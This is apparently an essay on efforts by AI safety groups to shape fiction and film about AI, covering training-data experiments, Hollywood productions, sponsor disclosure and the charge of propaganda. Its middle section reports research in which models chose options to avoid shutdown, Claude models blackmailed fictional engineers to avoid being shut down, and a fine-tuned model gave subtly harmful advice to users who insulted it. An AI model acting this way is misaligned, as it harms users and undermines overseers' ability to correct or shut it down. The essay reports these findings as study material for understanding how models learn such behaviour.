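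A newer argument for hopeful stories is that fiction may affect how AI systems behave. In its simplest form, the argument is that people who have learned from films to expect a hostile machine will treat it with hostility and get hostility back. Scientific American concluded that if fiction trains people to expect the worst from AI, they may get it, based on an experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and Arizona State University published in 2023.

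The researchers randomly divided 310 people into three groups. Each person spent up to half an hour with a chatbot that offered mental health support. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and the third that it was manipulative. All three groups used the same two chatbots. Half of each group used one based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

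According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people who heard the caring description believed it, as did 79% of those who heard the neutral one, but only 44% of those who heard the manipulative one. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that just 24% of people who heard the warning found the GPT-3 chatbot malicious. Pat Pataranutaporn, who co-led the study, suggested that people may want to judge an AI for themselves.

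People who thought the chatbot cared also wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly. The opposite happened with people who were suspicious of it, and both trends strengthened as the conversation went on. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the effect appeared with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA, as one would expect if the chatbot was responding to the tone of the user's messages.

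This is good evidence that expectations can affect the tone of a chat. It is much weaker evidence about fiction, because participants heard a short description and didn't watch a film. A gloomier conversation is very different from an AI that deceives its makers. The most successful description was also risky, since people who think a chatbot cares about them may follow its bad advice. Pataranutaporn asked Scientific American why science fiction can't give people hope, but Pattie Maes, the study's senior author, told MIT News that perhaps "we should prime people more to be careful".

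### Stories as training data

The other form of the argument, which Gwern's story about Clippy dramatizes, concerns the text that language models learn from. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes a feared loop in which people write stories about how AI behaves, companies train models on them, and the models then behave that way. A "hyperstition" is a fiction that helps to make itself true. An early paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), found the effect its title describes, though the documents were not novels.

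In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by training four small language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about fictional machines such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

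The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two options, one of which served a misaligned system's interests, such as avoiding shutdown. One set of situations came from articles that had also inspired the extra documents, and the other came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of those documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

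| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The extra documents about hostile AI made no difference to results on the textbook questions, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains many descriptions of hostile machines.

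Companies train a model further before they release it. After this further training, the model that had read extra text about hostile AI surprisingly chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct later. But the harm lasted when they added the documents about hostile AI only near the end of the initial training. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

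The models in this experiment were far smaller than commercial ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of doing real tasks. The researchers had the resources to train each version only once. Most of the extra documents were not stories. Fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. The researchers suspect that novels devote too many words to scenery and plot, and that a model this small couldn't apply lessons from everyday adventures to high-stakes decisions.

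Anthropic had better results with stories. In earlier tests, its Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on machine-written stories about admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that described a character's reasoning and emotions reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone. Few if any of these stories were about blackmail.

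Press coverage focused on novelists, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), but there is little evidence that their work was the cause. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blamed gaps in Anthropic's own safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats and hadn't prepared the model to act on its own with software tools. As Silicon Canals pointed out, the work didn't isolate science fiction as the cause. Showing that positive stories help doesn't prove that dystopian ones caused the problem. In a separate experiment that used no stories, a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas cut the average rate of misaligned behavior from 22% to about 1%.

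A model can also pick up behavior from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes further training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models copied helpful, polite characters more often than dismissive ones, in one case about 50% of the time compared with 10%.

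That result complicates the case for more accurate stories about misalignment. If the pattern extends to published fiction, a plausible, courteous AI that secretly betrays its users might be a worse influence than Skynet, which has little in common with a polite assistant. Nobody has tested this, and the stories in the experiment were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had hardly any plot.

### Whether writers should change their stories

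Taken literally, the training argument implies that writers should stop publishing stories about hostile AI and write kinder ones, at least for AI models to train on. Some writers have tried this. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked with Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, helped write a skeptical reply to the hyperstition worry. In a grants announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), Alexander recalled that the reply ended with a joke that, if the worry were correct, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve alignment.

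Aaron Silverbook took up the idea and received $5,000. The result, he explained in *Silicon Morality Plays*, was 5,000 AI-generated novels retelling old plots with a helpful AI that "doesn't turn evil in the third act". He offered them to AI companies, partly to learn quickly whether the hypothesis was wrong. Tice and colleagues thank his team for supplying stories for their experiments, so the disappointing result for fiction probably applies to novels like his. Sentient Futures' *Make the future non human beings deserve* announced $5,000 in prizes for essays and stories that would teach AI systems to protect animals and other sentient beings.

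The amount of text involved supports people who reject the implication for human writers. In the first stage of their experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) of documents about hostile AI. If a screenplay has 30,000 tokens, that equals more than 160,000 screenplays, yet it raised misaligned choices on one set of questions by only six percentage points. People also review and argue about a famous film online, so it accounts for more of the training text than its script alone, but its share is still tiny.

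Developers can also add good examples to the training text themselves, which is easier than asking novelists to write hopeful stories. Avoiding cautionary tales would harm human readers, because people can't prepare for a danger that nobody describes. The hopeful fiction that replaced them may not attract many readers either. *Machining Friction*, a newsletter essay, guessed that Silverbook's novels were "mind-numbingly dull", although he made them for AI models.

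The documents that helped most portrayed danger rather than utopia. In many of those used by Tice and colleagues, an AI considers a harmful action, sees why it would be tempting, and decides against it. The model trained with most discussion of AI removed from its data had few such examples, if any, and did worse than the model trained on many. Writers who want to help with training would therefore have to keep the danger in their stories, as Shepherd plans to do for human audiences.

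## Whether the efforts changed what got made

The choice between hope and warning matters only if a sponsor can affect what writers write and studios make. An organization could do this by changing a script that a studio was going to film anyway, or by paying for a work that nobody else would have financed. It could also change AI stories in general, so that even writers who never met an adviser imagined AI differently.

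The best evidence that a consultation changed a script would be drafts from before and after it, together with the expert's notes. Studios seldom release drafts, so researchers usually rely on confirmation from someone who controlled the production. Advisers and sponsors are less reliable sources because they have a reason to overrate their own influence.

Payments are easier to trace, but a creator who wins a grant might have found the money elsewhere. A funder could measure the effect of its grants by choosing at random among equally good proposals. If eight of ten funded films and three of ten rejected ones got made, the grants would have added five films.

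AI stories were likely to multiply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, even without these efforts. To show that the efforts shifted output as a whole, researchers therefore need a comparison as well as an early baseline like the Norman Lear Center's. A rise in stories about machines that do harm without malice, while stories about lost jobs or ruthless executives stayed level, would be stronger evidence than a rise in AI stories overall.

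### From documented to merely claimed

The known cases vary widely in how well anyone can confirm them.

| Work | What the outsiders did | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | FLI paid for the film | Russell's account of the funding | Documented |
| *Writing Doom* | FLI ran the contest that it won | Shepherd's account of the deadline and of a line she copied from FLI | Documented |
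| *Ex Machina* | Murray Shanahan commented on a nearly finished script | Shanahan's and Garland's own accounts | Documented, but a small change |
| *Merryville* | The Blue Sky contest asked for a hopeful future | Schwindt's statement on winning | Likely |
| "Killer Robots" | Human Rights Watch briefed the writers | The visitors' account and a campaign phrase in the dialogue | Plausible |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | The Science & Entertainment Exchange arranged advice | The program's own list of highlights | Merely claimed |

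The strongest evidence comes from short films that FLI paid for or prompted with a prize, but it shows only that money can get a short film made. In studio-funded work, the confirmed changes are minor or unrelated to AI, such as *Madam Secretary* replacing a country after a warning from OutRight. No studio appears to have confirmed that an AI safety organization changed the plot of a film. Nondisclosure agreements may hide some influence, but organizations can't claim credit for changes that nobody can verify.

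### What the Blue Sky awards bought

The Blue Sky contest for hopeful television pilots is the effort whose cost is easiest to calculate. According to Hollywood, Health & Society (2023), five finalists received $7,500 each and the winner received another $20,000, for a total of $57,500. Nearly 100 writers submitted scripts, so the organizers paid roughly $575 in awards per script. The Natural Resources Defense Council pays almost 35 times as much to have one climate script revised.

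The figure leaves out the cost of staff, judges and mentors. It also includes any scripts that entrants would have written anyway. If half the entrants had adapted pilots they were already writing, the contest produced about 50 new scripts, at $1,150 in awards each. Only the finalists received money and mentoring, and their awards averaged $11,500 per script.

It is unclear whether anyone has bought or produced *Merryville* or the other four finalists' scripts, which include Peter Andrews's *Inflection Points* and Nathan Patton's *The Things We Harvest*. The prize announcement names no buyer, network or studio, but it came out only six months after the finalists were chosen, and television sales often take longer. Without a sale, the partners' money paid for writing practice and introductions. If one script sold, their cost per script sold would be $57,500, about a fiftieth of what the script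 of *Alignment* reportedly sold for.

The contest probably turned Schwindt away from her usual dystopias, though she said she had already been looking for a chance to imagine a better world. She had also attended the Warner Bros. TV Writers' Workshop, so if *Merryville* reaches the screen, her earlier contacts may deserve some of the credit.

There is just as little evidence that the winning entries in FLI's worldbuilding contest changed what got made. There is no sign that a studio took up any of the winning worlds, and FLI itself produced the podcast series about them.

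### *Artificial*

No public information connects Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, the most prominent AI film of 2026, to an AI safety organization. Surf Wiki's *Artificial (upcoming film)* lists its producers as Simon Rich, who wrote the script, and three people from the film business.

Rich did have a source inside an AI company. In August 2023, three months before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, he wrote in *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares* that a childhood friend at OpenAI had shown him programs the public couldn't use. Some of what he saw was "so messed up" that he wrote his first opinion piece, so he was worried about AI before the events he would dramatize. The friend is evidently Dan Selsam, a computer scientist who appears with Rich in a documentary about their friendship. The International Documentary Association's *Josh's Wedding* page describes the two as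 having "colliding worldviews", so Selsam may not have meant to alarm him. The demonstration still seems to have affected Rich more than most briefings would. A safety group would find such a demonstration hard to copy, because usually only the companies can show a writer an unreleased model.

Dark Horizons' *More Details On Guadagnino's "Artificial" Film* relayed a 2025 report that the script had gone around several major studios for months. Amazon MGM took it on, and Guadagnino shot the $40 million film between July and October 2025. In February 2026 Amazon, which was investing $50 billion in OpenAI, signed a partnership with the company. *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (Coyle, 2026) reports that Amazon dropped the nearly finished film in June.

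Amazon said that another studio would serve the film better and, according to AceShowbiz, that the decision had nothing to do with the subject or the portrayal of Altman. Bogen reported instead that executives shelved the film because of Amazon's business ties with OpenAI. The timing supports Bogen's account, but Amazon may also have expected to lose money. Netflix and Focus Features also turned the film down (Loving, 2026, *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'*), and neither had Amazon's stake in OpenAI. Other studios may still have had their own reasons to avoid offending an AI company.

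Neon, an independent distributor with a strong record at the Oscars, bought the worldwide rights for an undisclosed sum. The film premiered at the New York Film Festival and opens in theaters on December 25. According to *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026), Altman had seen only the trailer when he told CNBC that it "looks like an awful movie".

The Amazon episode suggests that an organization trying to influence film could fund a good script, find a famous director and still lose the studio because the studio's parent company invests in AI. *Artificial* had a buyer waiting because it had stars and a director whom Neon wanted, but a film by unknown people might never have been released.

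### The thrillers and the student script

Joe Wright's *Alignment* has no known link to a safety organization either. Its title is a term from AI safety, which suggests the screenwriter, Natan Dotan, knew something about the subject, but by 2025 anyone who followed AI news could have learned the word.

The actor and filmmaker Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who teamed up with Anne Hathaway and Rian Johnson on an AI thriller in late 2024, has closer personal ties to the safety debate. His wife, Tasha McCauley, was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman, and he signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence that FLI supported. He therefore probably knows the arguments well, but no evidence has emerged that any organization paid for the thriller or advised on its script.

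*God Makers*, a screenplay by Quinn Spicker of the American Film Institute, tells the OpenAI story from the point of view of Helen Toner, another of those directors. It won the 2025 Sloan Student Grand Jury Prize, worth $20,000 and a year of mentoring. Sloan Science & Film's *2025 Sloan Student Prize Winners Announced* reports that the jury praised it for anchoring the story in the perspective of a woman in science. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funds the prize through its program for films about science, and the announcement mentions no AI safety organization. Spicker won the prize after writing the script, so it could have influenced the choice of subject only if Spicker had it in mind from the beginning. The Museum of the Moving Image scheduled a staged reading for April 2026, which is still far from a production.

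### What else could explain the films

Real events best explain the films' subject matter. *Artificial* and *God Makers* both retell the week when OpenAI's board fired Altman, and the fictional *Alignment* also has a board member who tries to stop an AI company. The firing gave screenwriters a deadline, a betrayal and a reversal, which are hard to invent for a story about software. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, who were worried about safety, took part in the firing and so helped cause these films, but only as a side effect of trying to govern a company.

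The 2023 strikes help explain the anger. Screenwriters stayed out for 148 days over streaming pay and the size of writers' rooms as well as AI. Fortune (2023) reported that no issue resonated more than the use of AI in script writing, although the writers had at first treated it as a lesser demand. Henerson (2026), writing for the Writers Guild, recalled that its members had watched the release of ChatGPT with "grim anticipation" as they prepared to negotiate. A writer who went through that strike doesn't need a nonprofit to suggest a story about a ruthless AI company.

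In *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech* (2026), Zeitchik interpreted four films from autumn 2026 as storytellers' revenge on the engineers who had threatened to replace them: *Artificial*, *Musk*, *The Social Reckoning* (about Mark Zuckerberg) and *You Can See Everything* (about Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company was a fraud). This interpretation fits *Artificial* better than the group as a whole. Holmes never threatened screenwriters' jobs, and Aaron Sorkin's quarrel with Zuckerberg is about what social media has done since *The Social Network*.

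A broader dislike of technology companies could explain all four films. Siegler (2026), in *Tech CEOs*, suspected that their timing was no coincidence, because anti-tech feeling was already spreading. He also noted that Hollywood often makes similar films at once, such as two volcano films in 1997 and two asteroid films in 1998. Studios watch one another and follow the same news, so several AI films could appear in one season without a campaign.

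The evidence on commercial demand is mixed. A buyer agreed to pay a first-time screenwriter a reported $3 million for *Alignment*, presumably expecting an audience, but several large studios turned down *Artificial* when it was almost finished. Chow warned that such films could set back the AI companies' plans or backfire on Hollywood, a risk that studios with technology deals may take seriously.

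The villains in this wave are mostly executives, which is evidence that the safety groups didn't have much influence. Emilia Javorsky of FLI wanted audiences to stop expecting malice, but *Artificial* just makes Altman malicious instead of the machine. The film still carries part of the safety message, since its hero is the researcher who tries to slow the company down, and Zeitchik thought it amplified Sutskever's concerns. Years of open letters and interviews by safety groups may have made such a hero easier for audiences to accept, but nobody has found a way to separate their effect from that of Altman's firing, which was front-page news.

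### How the unions answered the extinction warnings

Hollywood's workers had a chance to take up the safety groups' main worry in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, said AI could kill everyone within ten years. The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

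The Verge asked Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and other studios for their reaction. None replied, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East did. The article, excerpted in Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026), summarized the unions' message as a request to stay focused on what is already happening. For their members, that means digital copies of actors and tools that do the work of film crews. The Verge added that these tools don't seem as dangerous as the systems Coxon was warning about.

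Cheng (2026), in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, took a similar position in the Hollywood trade publication TheWrap. He called raising the threat of extinction laudable but thought the debate missed the more urgent need for oversight of the companies. The same Writers Guild of America East was a partner in the Blue Sky contest, so four years of contact with FLI had not made extinction the union's priority.

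The unions' answer also reflects their bargaining position, since they can negotiate over digital copies of actors but have no contract clause to offer against extinction. *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (Snow, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the industry was moving from resistance to cautious adoption of AI. The producer Kathleen Kennedy had quietly brought together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley, and in August the group published its first framework, which favored AI under human control (Rushfield, 2026, *First Look*; Rushfield was a participant).

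Unions and safety groups have found it easier to agree on legislation. Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood* reports that SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the vetoed California AI safety bill, and organized against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Actors could support both positions without worrying more about extinction than about their jobs. A safety group that wants writers' attention might therefore get further by helping their unions with a bill than by inviting them to more panels on superintelligence.

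## The propaganda charge and the artistic case against messages

People can object to these efforts even if the efforts changed little on screen. Some complain that audiences don't know who paid for a story. Others think that stories about AI catastrophe help the wrong side politically, and some novelists think that choosing a message in advance makes bad fiction. Critics call all of this "propaganda", but the complaints need different answers, since crediting a sponsor doesn't keep a film from being dull and a beautifully written story can still deceive people.

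### Whether viewers know who paid

A campaign can reach far more people through established creators than through its own channel. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Many of those viewers presumably already trusted the creators, so they have reason to want to know when a campaign is paying.

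American advertising rules offer a usable standard for disclosure. Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025) explains that people who endorse something must disclose a "material connection", such as a payment or a family tie, if a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it. Regulators had commercial endorsements in mind, and the rules may not cover a short film about a treaty, but the test still suits fiction. If a significant minority of viewers would be surprised to learn who paid for the story, what the payer asked for, or whether the payer could change the script, that information should appear in the credits and in the description beside the video. A notice on the sponsor's website is not enough, because most viewers will never visit it.

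*Slaughterbots* does fairly well on this test. Stuart Russell addresses the audience at the end, so anyone who watches that far will know the film isn't ordinary entertainment, and a credit names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as the funder. Creators in FLI's Digital Media Accelerator must disclose its support, but their viewers may not learn that FLI also has a list of preferred topics. FLI published the brief for its prizewinners, but someone who comes across "Writing Doom" on YouTube could still assume the award was for quality, when FLI's judges cared most about how well each entry conveyed the risks. Adding a sentence about the judging criteria to the credits would fix that.

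Other cases are harder to judge from outside. The Future of Life Institute features "A Seat at the Table", apparently Suzy Shepherd's 2026 film, among videos it describes as produced "ourselves, or in collaboration with other content creators". That could mean anything from full funding to help with publicity. Television viewers usually learn even less. When a foundation funds a program that puts writers in touch with an expert, the drama's credits are unlikely to mention the foundation. This omission matters less because the expert can't change the script.

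A worse example comes from the AI industry's supporters. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group that major figures in US technology support. The nonprofit was reportedly paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. OpenAI said it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no money, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A caption naming only the nonprofit would not tell viewers who funds it. An honest credit therefore has to name the original source of the money, and the same rule should apply when FLI pays through a university.

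Sponsors may reply that the people they pay believe what they are saying, which is probably true of most AI safety stories. YouTube calls this an endorsement, which Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines as a video made for an advertiser that reflects the creator's own opinions or experiences. But a sponsor can choose which sincere people to pay, and the audience then hears much more from them than from equally sincere people on the other side.

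### The opposite film

Shepherd raised a worry that disclosure would not resolve. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she said she was cautious about making any fiction film with a message because "it just feels like propaganda". She believed what she was saying and did not want to manipulate anyone, but she knew she could make another film in which AI risk didn't matter at all. She said a weak argument can make just as good a film as a strong one, and often a better one, because people want the world to have heroes. A film about a sinister government is much easier to make than one about officials who are selfish in some ways and trying hard in others. She called her position a bit "ethically dubious", then decided this was slightly too strong.

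Gus Docker, the host, replied that viewers who examine the case for worrying about AI will find good arguments. Shepherd agreed, or at least hoped, that her film was well supported. But Docker was defending the film's conclusion, and Shepherd was worried about its method. If a film with the opposite message would have moved the same viewers just as much, their reaction doesn't show that they learned something true.

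Docker also said that people resist attempts to inform them, that this resistance is perhaps healthy, and that fiction disarms them a little. Shepherd had already called fiction "a bit more sneaky" than documentary. Psychologists who study absorption in stories describe a similar effect. Campaigners usually see this effect as an advantage, but if the resistance protects people from bad arguments as well as good ones, storytellers who lower it take on more responsibility.

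"Writing Doom" can be partly defended against the propaganda charge because its characters argue aloud, so viewers can look for weaknesses in claims such as the chess comparison. *Slaughterbots* also made claims specific enough for Paul Scharre to dispute in print. A film that relied on a frightened child and ominous music would give skeptics much less to answer. But Shepherd wrote both sides of the argument in "Writing Doom" and wanted one to win, which limits this defense.

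### Whether catastrophe stories serve AI companies

In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated decision-making, published the political objection in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It begins with American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives exaggerate the harm their products might do one day, a new strategy that even the nuclear power industry never tried. In this account, the exaggeration makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

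The evidence is mostly about timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He doubted the executives had planned this in secret. He thought it more likely that they noticed the story worked, because politicians and journalists could relate to it more easily than to statistical bias.

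Kayser-Bril also wrote that the executives relied more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. If he is right, a vivid film about superintelligence could help the companies no matter who paid for it, because it would give the executives more images to use in their warnings.

One reply is that the moratorium letter of March 2023 came from FLI, which has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a company that hopes to sell superintelligence gains little from a ban. The executives who signed the letter and kept developing AI may have been insincere, but that doesn't show that the people who wrote it were. The release of ChatGPT is another possible explanation for the timing. It came between the documents that left out catastrophe and the speech that mentioned it, and it gave officials a new reason to take powerful AI seriously.

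The stories AI companies choose to fund also count against the theory. Google, which commissions short films, wanted ones that were not about doomsday, and Build American AI paid for positive messages about American technology. If stories of extinction reliably helped the industry, companies would probably commission some. But a company might want to reassure its customers while alarming legislators. Polls in which existential risk ranks low among the public's worries don't rule this out, because Kayser-Bril's argument was mainly about officials.

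David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made almost the opposite accusation. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium and who argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors. The point about money is fair and applies to fiction too, since FLI is much richer than anyone else who pays for AI safety stories. But it doesn't follow that the distrust is artificial, since the screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023 had formed their opinion at work.

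Kayser-Bril thought talk of catastrophe protected the industry, while Sacks thought it turned the public against the industry. A single film is unlikely to do both to the same viewers. But they could both be right if executives' warnings help AI companies while nonprofits' films hurt those companies.

Hopeful stories face a similar complaint. Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* that science-fiction futures distract people from global warming, inequality and nuclear war, according to Science News' review, *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. This criticism applies more to FLI's contest about the year 2045 than to its films, because "Artificial Escalation" is about nuclear war and *Slaughterbots* is about a weapon that governments could already regulate.

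Writers can answer part of the political objection by building the plot around people who could have chosen otherwise, such as a board that ignores its own engineers, as the characters in *Alignment* fear theirs will. If a machine simply wakes up and attacks, nobody in the story has to answer for building it. Cheng called the debate over extinction a distraction from the lack of oversight of AI companies, and would have little reason to object to a thriller about that problem.

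### Le Guin and Orwell on messages

Ursula K. Le Guin, who wrote *The Left Hand of Darkness*, would have disliked any themed contest. Children used to ask her how she made up a story to fit her message. "I don't speak message. I speak story," Le Guin wrote in *A Message About Messages*. She asked why anyone would invent characters and scenery if a few abstract words could replace the story. In her view, people usually treat fiction as a candy coating on something bitter. Many AI campaigners openly hold that view of fiction, and FLI's director has called art a tool for education. Experiments have found no clear advantage for stories over factual messages with the same content, so these campaigners also have to explain why they don't just publish the message.

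Le Guin also argued from how writers work. In a talk quoted in The Marginalian's *Inner Preacher vs. Inner Teacher* (2017), she said that she may find truths in a story as she writes it, but that she doesn't put them there. She considered even a humble sermon "an act of aggression". In her view, a work written to bring about a specific result, even a good one, "has abdicated its first duty", which is to find its own right shape.

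"Writing Doom" shows how much a writer can discover while working to a brief. Shepherd had to read up on why people couldn't just turn the machine off, and she learned something she hadn't expected. But if her reading had convinced her that they could, she would no longer have had an entry for the contest.

Le Guin rejected "art for art's sake" and accepted that she had a responsibility to her readers, but she wanted to leave a silence around the words in which readers could form their own truths. Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* similarly leaves players to decide for themselves what they have been doing for the past few hours.

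George Orwell (1940) wrote in *Charles Dickens* that every novelist has a message, "whether he admits it or not", and that all art is propaganda, though not all propaganda is art. Lighter (2014), in *All art is propaganda*, credits the claim that all art is propaganda to the novelist Upton Sinclair. Sinclair was still repeating it in 1960, when he added that people call art great if it supports a country's established institutions and propaganda if it opposes them. By that reasoning, a gentle film about a hologram, paid for by Google, can pass as plain entertainment more easily than a film about a reckless AI company.

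Dickens interested Orwell as a writer who was always preaching but still created memorable characters. Orwell thought the preaching was the source of Dickens's invention, because "you can only create if you can care." But he also thought the unmistakable mark of Dickens's writing was the unnecessary detail. In one comic story, a child who has swallowed a necklace begins to rattle while the family is eating a baked shoulder of mutton with potatoes under it. The mutton doesn't advance the plot. A detail like that wouldn't raise a story's score on "conveying the risks" either, and some of FLI's judges complained about length.

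Orwell compared Dickens with Charles Reade, a better-informed novelist who exposed particular abuses one at a time and probably changed public opinion "on a few minor but important points". Dickens attacked the courts, the schools and Parliament but hardly ever suggested what should replace them. A nonprofit promoting a treaty has reason to prefer Reade's approach, and may be right to if the treaty matters more than the book, but people probably won't still be reading the book in a century.

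Orwell also complained in the essay that Dickens's characters "never learn, never speculate", while Tolstoy's are still growing. Message fiction shares this weakness. In a story with a fixed conclusion, the skeptic often exists to be corrected and the expert to correct him. In Shepherd's film, Jerry, the head writer, does change, but Max ends up believing roughly what he believed at the beginning.

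In a wartime talk, Orwell said that many young British writers of the 1930s had tied themselves to official Marxism, which demanded loyalty to Russia, and that the assumptions behind their work collapsed when Russia signed a pact with Hitler. He concluded that a writer can't give up intellectual integrity for a creed and remain a writer. AI safety groups demand nothing like that loyalty, but their positions also change. In 2022 FLI paid for depictions of worlds in which artificial general intelligence had arrived and life was good. Three years later it paid for work based on an essay against building it, so an author who had adopted FLI's view each time would have had to change sides.

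Even so, Orwell did not want fiction without politics. He admitted in "Why I Write" that he had produced "lifeless books" whenever he lacked a political purpose, a passage that City Tech OpenLab's *ENG 1141* (2022) includes for creative writing students. Flying Pigs on Parade's *politics and art* quotes his statement that *Animal Farm* was the first book in which he consciously tried to fuse political and artistic purpose. The book has a clear message, and it succeeded. But nobody had given Orwell a brief, and he was free to follow his purpose wherever it led. The artistic objection is therefore stronger when it concerns who chooses the purpose and whether the writer may abandon it halfway through.

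### Writers who call themselves entertainers

Some science-fiction writers say it isn't their job to guide the real world. Charles Stross, whose novels include *Accelerando*, wrote in *Scientific American* that authors like him are "popular entertainers" who want to earn a living, and that any foresight is "strictly coincidental". He complained that rich technologists had mistaken warnings for a road map, and cited a well-known joke about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, told the magazine *Nautilus* that fiction should not be a tool for steering the real world, and that morals and agendas in stories annoy him.

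Stross's own account makes the refusal harder to sustain. He argued that science fiction recycles its earlier material, so writers who only want to amuse people still pass on the politics of the magazine editors of the 1920s and 1930s. If so, a writer who takes no advice and has no message will probably repeat somebody else's, and the killer robot is a good example. The Marginalian's *Why Writers Write* (2012) quotes Orwell's related point that the wish to keep art out of politics "is itself a political attitude". Stross also told Nautilus that he regretted not stressing in *Accelerando* how terribly the arrival of superhuman AI turns out for humanity, which suggests that he wants to warn readers as well as entertain them.

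Other writers doubted that readers would take the intended message from a story. Cory Doctorow's first novel was about how horrific an economy based on reputation would be, and readers kept sending him friendly emails saying they were going to build one. Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, which defends the genre against Stross, gives a similar example from nonfiction. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of 1980s bond trading, and fans asked him how to become bond traders. Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that writers control only the order of their words. N.K. Jemisin went further and called it infantilizing to suppose that fiction makes people do things. In her view, billionaires who cite a novel are avoiding responsibility for their own choices.

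The best case for warnings comes from David Brin, who told Nautilus that retired officers credit *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe*, *On the Beach* and *WarGames* with changes that helped prevent an accidental war. The evidence for *WarGames* is good, at least on computer security, but Brin offered only the officers' word for the others. Still, all four are well-made stories with an obvious point, so they are a fair answer to anyone who thinks a purpose must ruin a film. They don't answer Le Guin, who was describing what she herself couldn't do.

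### Which routes are most exposed

The objections apply unequally to the ways in which a safety group can reach a story.

| Route | Viewers misled about the sponsor | Story serves the sponsor's politics | Message limits the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Medium | Low | Low |
| Themed prize | High | Medium | Medium |
| Commissioned script | Medium | High | High |

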